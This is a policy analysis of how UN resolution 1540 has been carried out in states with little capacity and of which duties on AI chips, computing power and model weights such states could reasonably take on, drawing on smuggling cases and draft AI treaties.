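Somalia offers a stronger case for such checks. The armed group Al-Shabaab has made its own explosives since at least mid-2017, using chemicals common in mining, farming and construction. According to UNODA and SAIIA, exporters sent large quantities of toxic dual-use chemicals without effective checks on who would use them, even though some had no known industrial market. In 2019 the Council restricted exports of certain bomb ingredients to Somalia. Resolution 1540 doesn't cover conventional bombs, but a customs officer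 who learns to question shipments of their ingredients can also question shipments of chemicals that the resolution does cover. Somalia has never filed a 1540 report, but it would benefit more than most countries from officers with this skill.

Some training already follows this logic. UNODA reported that in March 2026 Uganda hosted a course for African officials on stopping illicit transfers of chemicals in fragile and conflict-affected areas. The Uganda Revenue Authority helped organise it, which brought in people who collect duties and open containers.

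However, the two purposes overlap only partly. A port scanner can find rifles and may reveal an undeclared machine, but it can't show whether a pump meets an engineering threshold. A licensing office for dual-use exports does almost nothing about malaria or gun crime. Joint programmes will therefore probably strengthen inspection and record-keeping but leave the most specialised work undone. McAllister's letter shows that the goals are compatible, but it is harder to show that pursuing them together improves results at a port.

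### The Caribbean programme

No member of the Caribbean Community, a bloc of mostly small states, asked to speak in the 2004 debate. The Community later set up its own 1540 programme with a regional coordinator and support from the Stimson Center. The programme presented weapons controls as part of a wider effort to secure ports and borders against guns and drugs, which worry Caribbean governments most. When the Council held a debate for the resolution's tenth anniversary, Trinidad and Tobago spoke for all the Community's members (United Nations, 2014).

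All fourteen of the region's independent members have filed at least one report on resolution 1540, but by October 2022 several of the same small foreign ministries had sent nothing on the North Korea sanctions. One plausible reason is that a coordinator could help with the 1540 reports. However, some states reported before the coordinator's programme began, and the 1540 Committee may simply have pressed states harder for reports.

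The record on legislation is weaker, and several members still have gaps in their laws on chemical or biological weapons. A regional coordinator can draft a report or explain a model law, but only a national parliament can pass legislation.

In 2026 Haiti named a diplomat at its UN mission in New York as a point of contact for the resolution. That person can answer the committee's letters but is far from customs operations in Port-au-Prince, so it is still unclear who will take over the work at home.

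### Africa's free trade area

The African Continental Free Trade Area, under which trading began in January 2021, is meant to join 55 African Union members, with 1.3 billion people, in a single market. UNODA and SAIIA cite forecasts that it will raise trade within Africa by 40% and demand for freight by nearly 28% by 2030, with some of the fastest growth in chemicals and medicines. More of the goods crossing African borders will then have both civilian and weapons uses.

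The agreement's rules on goods already let a member restrict trade to meet its obligations under the UN Charter. A government can therefore stop a controlled shipment without breaking its trade commitments, but the agreement doesn't require it to look for one. The policy brief proposes using the trade area's institutions to fill that gap. They could develop model control lists and common guidance on licensing, brokering and transit, and train customs officers under the trade secretariat's 2022 agreement with the World Customs Organization.

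Vaccine production is one reason a trade ministry might care about security controls. African governments want the continent's factories to supply 60% of its vaccine doses by 2040, up from about 1%. Some of the equipment these factories use to grow microbes can also help to make biological weapons, so exporting countries control its sale. A supplier will sell more readily to a country that can show the equipment will stay in the vaccine plant. Customs officers who check the equipment's paperwork may also get better at spotting counterfeit medicines.

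The proposal's best feature is that it would involve different officials. When the brief appeared, 32 African states had named points of contact for resolution 1540, and almost 70% of these were in foreign or defence ministries. Trade ministries and customs services have more daily contact with cargo and more to gain from smooth exports.

The economic case for export controls is still mostly an assertion. The brief's growth figures cover the free trade area as a whole, and it does not estimate how much trade the controls would add or how much delay they would cause. Traders want the new market to move goods faster, so they will notice the delays first. The European Union and the United States paid for the brief. An official from the trade area's secretariat attended the expert meeting that reviewed it, which is a useful start but falls well short of African governments asking for the controls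 themselves.

### Do national action plans help?

In a voluntary national action plan, a government states what it still has to do under resolution 1540 and how it intends to do it. The 1540 Committee had received plans from 38 states by March 2023, three more than a year earlier, but only one more state sent one in the next three years.

Costa Rica began work on its plan in August 2025 at a workshop led by the counter-terrorism committee of the Organization of American States. The government then identified its priority areas. At the second workshop in April 2026, officials worked on turning those priorities into specific measures, and the foreign ministry coordinated them. Eugenia Gutiérrez Ruíz, a senior official there, stressed that the process was nationally led.

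Outsiders did a lot of the organising. UNODA ran the second workshop with the 1540 Committee and the Organization of American States, Germany paid for it, and the UN provided the building. UNODA was already calling Costa Rica's experience a model while officials were still writing the plan. The claim of national leadership could still be true, since a government can lead a process that someone else pays for. A better test will be whether Costa Rica spends its own money on the measures and keeps working on them when no workshop is due.

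It is unclear whether states with plans implement more. The committee counts the plans, and Bosman's *Towards the Next Decade* treats them as a sign of readiness and willingness, but neither compares states that have plans with states that don't. A simple comparison would be misleading because governments that are keen to implement are more likely to write plans. A plan, like a first report, can also raise a state's score just by listing laws the state already had.

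Researchers could instead track each state's matrix from before its plan to several years after, and compare it with the matrices of similar states without plans. The committee's 2027 review should produce new matrices to use. The results would be rough with only 39 states, but more useful than another count of plans.

### When leaders take ownership for their own ends

Research on foreign-funded reform of armies and police supports the general case for local control. In *No Ownership, No Commitment* (2007), Laurie Nathan, a South African scholar of security reform, argues that outsiders should stop seeking local support for donor-designed projects and instead support projects that local people start. By this standard, Costa Rica's plan looks better than a consultant's draft, though the UN and its partners had an unusually large part in it.

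A "local" security agenda can be that of the president's office. Jonathan Fisher and David Anderson's *Authoritarianism and the securitization of development in Africa* (2015) shows that governments in Chad, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda actively promoted a Western security agenda because it brought money and equipment for their armies and made donors more reluctant to criticise them.

Uganda passed an anti-terrorism act in 2002, the year after resolution 1373. In November 2005, three months before an election, a military court charged the main opposition leader, Kizza Besigye, with terrorism. Ethiopia passed an anti-terrorism law in 2009, and its prime minister, Meles Zenawi, defended it by saying it was copied from the best foreign laws. In 2012 a court used it to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison.

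The counter-terrorism agenda gave these governments a respectable reason for broad new powers, and foreign partners who wanted such laws passed. Their wish to silence opponents did not come from the Security Council, and Uganda also charged Besigye with treason, a much older crime.

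## Could AI chips, computing power and models escape control through states with no AI industry?

AI chips have probably already escaped control through states with no AI industry. American prosecutors allege that traders moved billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asia to China. So far, the most important places are trading centres and countries with large data centres, much like the hubs that the Khan network used. Few of them are poor. Computing power is harder to control than chips because customers can rent it from abroad. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are harder still to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

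### What could reach the island?

The hypothetical island of 300,000 people builds no AI, but all three things could reach it or pass through it.

A local trading company could buy servers containing AI chips and resell them abroad, or a crate of servers could change ships in the port, as the vacuum pumps did. Customs officers would at least have physical goods to inspect.

A foreign company could also build a data centre on the island. Officials would know about the building, because its owner would need land and a lot of electricity, but they might not know who was using the chips inside. The users could be anywhere, because they send data and get results back over the internet, so nothing passes through the port. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still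 rent time on one in another country.

Finally, someone could keep a copied model on a server in a state with no AI industry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No customs service could reliably find such a drive, however many officers it had.

### American rules now cover rented computing power

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for such chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

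Its replacement took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The US government cited the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also restores licence requirements for three existing groups of countries, which include China, the Gulf states and some very poor countries under American arms embargoes, such as Somalia and South Sudan.

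A second requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

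The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one. Some commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

The rule also covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may challenge them.

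These duties fall on companies, so they apply on the island even if its parliament never passes an export control law. This avoids many of the problems that have slowed the implementation of resolution 1540, such as the shortage of legal drafters. But American officials still have to find out who is using the machines. To do that, they need to know where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, and few jurisdictions are good at revealing this.

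Large computing customers should be easier to investigate than a typical shell company. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 760 chips for a year would cost about $13 million. A data centre operator has good reason to ask a customer of that size where its money comes from, although it may be reluctant to lose the business.

### Malaysia's permits

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit, under its catch-all clause, to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country. The requirement covers chips that leave Malaysia, so the government can't use it to find out who is using the ones that stay.

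Malaysia's government may try to close that gap. On 12 November 2026 it said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Such a law would need inspectors who understand both computing and company ownership. The trade ministry already struggles to keep experienced export control staff, so it may find these inspectors hard to recruit.

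Malaysia also has an economic reason to be cautious. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the American measures would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centres, and that Malaysia could be affected most. Downs and colleagues would expect such a government to enforce controls weakly unless it faced a penalty for doing so. The threat of losing access to Nvidia chips may be a sufficient penalty, since data centres are worth very little without chips.

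### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data-centre company registered in Singapore, is the best-documented case. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to media reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that American officials noticed its chip imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

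The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and American officials inspected the company in Singapore.

Singapore's police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed separately since February 2025. They learned of the American interest only on the day of the inspection, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Two capable governments had therefore investigated the same company for about four months without Singapore knowing about the American case.

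Companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. They could not establish this from declarations made in Singapore, so they needed records from the countries at both ends of the route. They asked the American authorities several times for help getting information from Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers, but say they received little.

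In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. According to Evertiq, Megaspeed says it takes export controls "extremely seriously", has cooperated with the American authorities and has hired a law firm to count its chips.

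A lack of staff or money explains very little of this. Singapore had difficulty because the evidence and suspects were abroad and its officials were not enforcing American law. In a statement, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Singapore instead prosecutes people for lying within its borders. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud in buying servers. One case began with an anonymous tip-off, according to Fortune (2025).

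A duty that bound every state would no longer be unilateral, so Singapore would have less reason to leave enforcement to Washington. This is a fairly good argument for a universal rule on chips, but it concerns a rich trading state and doesn't show that the same rule would achieve much in Malawi.

### The American prosecutions

The Megaspeed investigation has since become part of a criminal case in New York. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. The alleged scheme was worth $2.5 billion and used a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). An FBI official said in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the defendants had deceived auditors and hidden their customers' identities.

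On 8 December prosecutors unsealed charges against another man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group obtained servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Shao and one of the men charged in March are fugitives.

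If the allegations are true, the route began with people inside an American company who knew the product and its buyers. A better customs service in the transit country might have found the servers, but Supermicro was better placed to ask where they were going.

The US government charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations between President Trump's return to office and November 2026. The alleged smuggling totals billions of dollars. Fortune describes two much smaller attempts that officers stopped, one involving ten supercomputers and the other 50 Nvidia H200 chips.

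Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. With a range that wide, the estimate would have to fall very far before anyone could conclude that enforcement was working.

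Megaspeed's reported purchases of $4.8 billion would amount to about 120,000 chips if each cost $40,000, including its share of the server. This is a rough estimate for one company, and it doesn't show how many of those chips reached China.

### Controls on models

The January 2025 rule also introduced a general control on exporting the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally removed that control, although the United States has tightened its control of chips.

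The US government can act against a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the American AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government could do this quickly because the developer was in the United States, so it did not have to wait for all 193 UN member states to pass laws.

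China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use by foreigners through a website or app. It also exempts technology that developers have already released as open source. A Chinese company might therefore need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre on the island, while islanders could use the same model online without it.

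The exemption reflects a practical limit. Companies in China, the United States and France have published the weights of strong models, and no government can recall the copies that people around the world have downloaded. The best open models are some months behind the best private ones, so guarding private weights can delay the spread of new abilities. But the delay may be short, and it depends much more on the developer's security than on border controls.

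Someone who steals a large model can run one copy on a few servers, but needs a data centre to serve millions of people or train a successor. Controlling chips can therefore limit what a thief does with stolen weights, although it won't prevent harm that requires only one working copy.

### How AI compares with nuclear material and money

Resolution 1540 and the FATF standards deal with very different things, and AI has some features of both.

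| | Nuclear material | Money | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Fewer than 20 countries enrich uranium | Every country has banks or other payment firms | A few designers and even fewer advanced factories | A few leading developers, many publishers of open models |
| Visibility | Radiation and large plants help, but shielding can hide material | Banks keep records, cash leaves few | Servers look like other freight, large data centres are conspicuous | Almost none |
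| Ease of copying | Impossible to copy | Hard to counterfeit, easy to move | Very hard to copy | Perfect copies at almost no cost |
| Legitimate demand | Small for weapons-grade material, larger for reactor fuel | Universal | Very large | Very large, and growing |
| Who gains from a breach | A few governments or armed groups, and their suppliers | Criminals, and the firms that earn fees from them | Restricted buyers, resellers and some data-centre owners | Rivals, criminals and ordinary users who want a cheaper model |

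Chips are the easiest part of AI to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips sold outside China, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. A government that can influence those two companies can affect most of the supply. The November rule therefore also restricts how chip factories can show that a customer's design is not a controlled chip.

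The manufacture of advanced AI chips is easier to control than that of the Khan network's centrifuges, because small factories could make many of the centrifuge parts but could not make an advanced AI chip, even with the design drawings.

Legitimate demand makes AI chips harder to police than weapons-grade uranium, which is obviously suspect when an officer finds it in a container. An AI server is probably an ordinary purchase, so the officer needs to know the buyer and the final destination, which donated radiation detectors can't reveal, before deciding whether to stop it.

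Rented computing power is more like banking. The service moves instantly across borders, and controlling it depends on knowing who the customer really is. The FATF's experience is discouraging, because firms in rich countries often failed to ask who their customers were. But there are far fewer large data centres than banks, and a data centre can't move its chips as quickly as a bank can move money.

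Model weights are harder to control than nuclear material or money. When a bank sends a million dollars abroad, it no longer has the money, and its books must show where it went. Someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A universal duty to inspect borders would do almost nothing to stop such copying.

### Where the computing power is

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI published a survey of the world's AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the survey, China about 15% and all other countries about 10%. The exact shares are uncertain because the survey covered only a small part of the world's capacity and owners don't disclose every site. The same year, Oxford University researchers looked at large cloud companies and found AI data centres in only a little over 30 countries, very few of them in Africa.

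These figures are more than a year old, and companies have built many data centres since. The new American rule is a more recent indication of where officials see a risk. Singapore is a high-income country, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil are upper-middle-income.

Poor states are unattractive for large data centres because the machines need reliable electricity, fast internet connections and people to maintain them. The 120,000 chips that Megaspeed could have bought would use about 180 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. That is probably more than the island can generate.

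The American threshold is much lower, however. About 760 H100 chips would need a little over one megawatt, which the island could supply, and they could fit in a building no larger than a supermarket. The island might therefore host enough computing power to reach the American threshold, though far too little to train a leading model.

Chips in transit don't need much electricity, so smugglers could move them through a poorer country if the five named in the rule became too risky. North Korean ships similarly changed flags after registries expelled them. But smugglers would still want frequent flights or sailings and a bank that could handle large payments, which favours another trading hub over a country such as South Sudan.

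Cheap electricity could bring some poorer states into the market sooner. Ethiopia, a low-income country, has sold hydropower to foreign bitcoin miners, who, like AI companies, fill buildings with specialised computers. AI companies may not follow them, because they need better connections and more expensive machines. If they do, the government will have at least one way to notice them, because its electricity company will have to supply the power.

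## What is the least that a state with no AI industry could be asked to do?

A state with no AI industry could at first be asked to do three things: name an official whom other governments can reach, report once a year whether it has any large data centres, and hold a shipment when another government warns that it is suspicious. Heavier duties could begin when large numbers of chips arrive. This minimum is an inference from how states have carried out similar duties on weapons and money. The draft treaties on AI would mostly require much more.

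### What the proposals would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed draft treaties. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until researchers can make it safe. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

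Every party, with or without AI developers, would have 120 days to find each group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have to put these chips in declared buildings, send the treaty body a register of their locations and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and accept on-site inspectors.

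A state with no such chips would file a blank form for the register every three months. Its officials would still have to look for undeclared chips, and its parliament would have to ban large-scale training and some AI research. The United States and China would pay the treaty body's regular budget. They would also start as the only members of its governing council, each with a veto, so other countries would have even less say than they do in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

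In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules on frontier AI (the most capable models), and that countries without a certificate be barred from importing advanced chips. Taken literally, this would require a small state to have rules for an industry it doesn't have before its university could import a few chips. Exempting small purchases would solve that problem.

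Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model because countries that join it accept restrictions in return for access to peaceful technology. They propose a global registry of computing power and quotas on chip production. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) had already described a similar registry, in which countries would have a duty to tell an international organisation where their advanced AI chips are and to keep that list up to date.

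*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including the one by Scher and colleagues. Seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and only two require computing providers to check their customers. It assesses technical feasibility but leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which have caused much of the trouble low-capacity states have had with other security duties.

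Other proposals start from the FATF. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an organisation that would set AI standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes continuous assessments that affect a country's international reputation, which is close to how the FATF applies pressure. Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model* recommends regional bodies like the FATF's, but argues that the FATF's periodic assessments and lists probably would not transfer easily to AI safety.

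Resolution 1540 has attracted less attention as a model for controlling chips. Punzi's *New technologies and AI* (2024) considers the resolution's future in light of AI, but mainly discusses military uses. Four countries in the Security Council made a statement on AI but did not claim to govern the technology, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

Existing law requires very little. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in 2024. It creates no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

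### What governments asked for at the UN

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and participants called for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The co-chairs concluded that countries need to build capacity as well as gain access to AI, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

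Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the Dialogue can't impose duties on the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on basics such as common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A small state could probably do this, because much of the work is adopting documents that others have written.

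In September 2026 Finland and Norway called for pre-release testing of frontier models, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards an international institution. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch. Testing would fall mainly on companies and governments in countries that develop such models, so a state with no AI industry would probably have little to do.

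### Seven possible duties

The table lists seven duties that a universal agreement could include. The staff needs are estimates based on similar work in other fields, because none of these duties yet applies to all states for AI.

| Duty | Staff and skills in a small state | Closest existing duty | How states have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point | One official for a few days a year | Contact point for resolution 1540 (voluntary) | 157 of 193 states had one by March 2026 |
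| Give notice of large data centres | The same official, with help from the planning office and electricity company | Annual chemical weapons declaration | Mauritania, which has never reported on resolution 1540, filed on time in 2025 and 2026 |
| Register large chip imports | One customs or trade official, part-time | Arms Trade Treaty report on imports and exports | 61% of the reports for 2025 had arrived by late August 2026 |
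| Control re-export and transit | A legal drafter, two or three licensing officers, trained customs staff and an engineer on call | Resolution 1540, paragraph 3(d) | 51% of border and export measures on record worldwide, 27% in Africa |
| Make computing providers check customers | One or two supervisors who understand cloud services and company ownership | FATF rules on customer checks | 10% of 120 jurisdictions supervised private firms effectively |
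| Ban unauthorised large-scale training | A drafter for several weeks, then investigators and a technical expert if a case arises | Offence of financing terrorism | 11 of 12 Pacific island states have the offence, none has held a terrorism trial |
| Admit inspectors | An escort, visas and a legal right of entry | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections | The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities |

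Inspection is the most intrusive duty but not the most expensive for a poor state, because foreign specialists would do most of the technical work. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA also uses more than 1,400 cameras to monitor nuclear sites. A government wouldn't need to train its own inspectors, though it may well object to foreign ones for political reasons.

Transit control takes the most local expertise and has one of the worst records. A state could instead accept a narrower duty to hold a particular shipment when another government gives it a credible warning. Customs would need the legal power to hold the shipment and a staffed phone line, but not an engineer or a licensing office. Italian officials did much the same with the Khan network's containers at Taranto. The duty would not cover shipments that nobody abroad had noticed, but a small customs service would probably miss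 most of those anyway.

The offence of training an AI model above the computing limit would be very hard to prosecute, though easy to draft. A prosecutor would have to prove how many operations a computer had performed, and probably that the operator knew the limit. A country could wait to create the offence until it has enough chips for a training run of that size.

### The island before and after a data centre

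Until someone builds a data centre on the hypothetical island, its contact would file an annual form reporting no large data centres and no large chip imports. The form might take two or three days to complete.

How soon the island would have anything to do depends on the threshold. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cover a business that bought three servers with eight H100s each, worth about $750,000 in total. Two other proposals in the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten would start licensing at computing speeds equal to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The threshold in the American export rule of November 2026 is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A threshold of 16 H100s could require a university laboratory to register, while a threshold of 1,000 would leave the island with nothing to do until someone built a sizeable data centre.

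Now suppose a foreign firm builds a data centre with 5,000 H100s. At $40,000 per chip, including servers, the equipment would cost about $200 million. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would draw 7.5 megawatts. The site would be well above all four thresholds, so every duty would apply.

| Duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point | One official | The same official, with a technical deputy |
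| Data-centre notice | "None", once a year | Location, owner and capacity, with updates when they change |
| Import register | Empty | 5,000 serial numbers, supplied by the operator |
| Re-export and transit | Hold a shipment after a warning | Also approve any resale or export of the data centre's chips |
| Customer checks | No firms to supervise | The operator identifies large customers and their owners |
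| Training offence | Not yet needed | In force before the chips arrive |
| Inspection | Only if another state has evidence of a hidden site | Regular visits or continuous monitoring |

The duties should start when the firm applies for land and electricity. Export control laws took years to pass in both the UAE and Malaysia, so a government that waited until the chips arrived would probably be too late. A government could write the duties into the firm's building permit or investment contract, which might not need a new act of parliament.

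The data centre could also pay for its own supervision. If the firm rented out all 5,000 chips year-round at $2 per chip per hour, it would earn about $88 million a year, and a 1% fee would raise nearly $900,000, which should cover several supervisors. However, the island might waive the fee to attract the investment, and the firm might hire away anyone the government trained. Tanzania's trouble with its private ship registry shows that a state also needs officials who can check what a company tells them.

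The island might be better placed than foreign intelligence agencies to notice the site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are harder to identify because their cooling equipment resembles that on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. But a new customer drawing 7.5 megawatts would stand out on a small island's grid, so the electricity company would know about the site before any satellite detected it. In a large country, the same demand might go unnoticed.

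Whether the site could break a training ban depends on the treaty's compute limit. Scher and colleagues' limit is 10^24 operations, and under their assumptions 5,000 H100s would reach it in a little over two days. The same chips would take about 23 days to reach the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues (10^25), and more than six years to reach the highest limits in the comparison (10^27). Under the highest limits, inspectors would have little reason to watch this site every day.

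### Could someone else do the work?

An alternative that would require very little of the island is to control the few companies that chipmaking depends on. These include TSMC, the only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that authorities could track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared building, and could still do so if the threshold fell.

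This is the strongest case against a universal duty to watch ports, because a few factories are much easier to supervise than 193 customs services. But it is weaker for chips that buyers already have. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. The alleged diversion by Supermicro insiders also shows that a supplier's own records may be false.

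Cloud companies could check who rents their chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) both treat these companies as a point of control. The island would then rely on a large foreign company's head office to check customers at the local site. These checks would not cover a firm that used its own chips and rented none of them out.

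Tracking could also be built into the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that tamper-resistant modules would let authorities verify a chip's use wherever it went. That would suit a state with few inspectors, but the technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to treaties still need research or are speculative. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years, and note that owners of existing chips could refuse to install tracking software. Their draft treaty would also let its governing council disable chips remotely. A government might not want to run public services on a data centre that the United States and China could jointly switch off.

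Regional bodies could share specialists among their members. The FATF's regional bodies both assess and help their members, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). They can also keep working with countries after the pressure of being on the grey list ends. Algeria and Namibia have left the list and will continue to work with their regional bodies, according to FATF (2026).

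One regional office could keep the AI chip register, employ an engineer and answer warnings at night for several islands. If each of eight islands received five licence applications a year, the office would handle 40, which would give its staff some practice. Each island's parliament would still have to give the office legal powers.

These alternatives fit together reasonably well. Chipmakers would report where they sent large orders, the receiving state would confirm that the chips had arrived, and a regional engineer would investigate any discrepancy between the two accounts. Confirming a specific delivery would be much easier for the state than searching the whole country for hidden chips.

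### Would a low minimum create havens?

A low minimum could attract developers who want to avoid scrutiny. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more countries is that bad actors can move or hide their location. If only a few states had to act, a company could put its data centre in a state that did not.

Duties that start with the chips would answer much of this objection, because they would apply wherever a firm built. The Khan network also suggests that smugglers prefer busy trading centres to the poorest states. A hub such as Singapore or Dubai would therefore have to control transit from the beginning, even if it trained no models. The volume of AI servers passing through a port could trigger that duty.

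Technical progress weakens this answer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years, and almost any country could host them. Governments could lower the threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that simply lowering it to catch very small systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Any agreement that asks little of states with no AI industry should therefore include regular reviews of the threshold.

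If every state were asked for the full set of duties from the beginning, many would probably pass a law and leave it unused, as they have with other security duties. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association reports that 22 of Africa's 54 states ended up on the FATF's grey list after its fourth round of evaluations. South Africa has far more lawyers and computer scientists than most of them, yet it withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 and had no rules aimed at general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

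Supporters of a strict treaty can argue that if one hidden project could cause a catastrophe, a minimum that suits small states may be too low to keep everyone safe. That is a good reason to monitor large groups of chips closely wherever they are, but a much weaker reason to make a state with no chips set up a licensing office, because unused laws would not find the hidden project.

### Access in return for compliance

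Several proposals offer access to chips as the reward for joining. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to countries outside their treaty. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless the members decided to stop that too. The NPT shows that such an exchange can attract wide membership, since 191 states have joined it. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew.

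This reward would matter most to countries that want data centres, such as Malaysia. The island has no plans to buy thousands of chips, so losing the right to buy them would barely affect it. Losing online access to AI models would be a much heavier penalty, but it would punish the island's schools and hospitals for gaps in its customs service.

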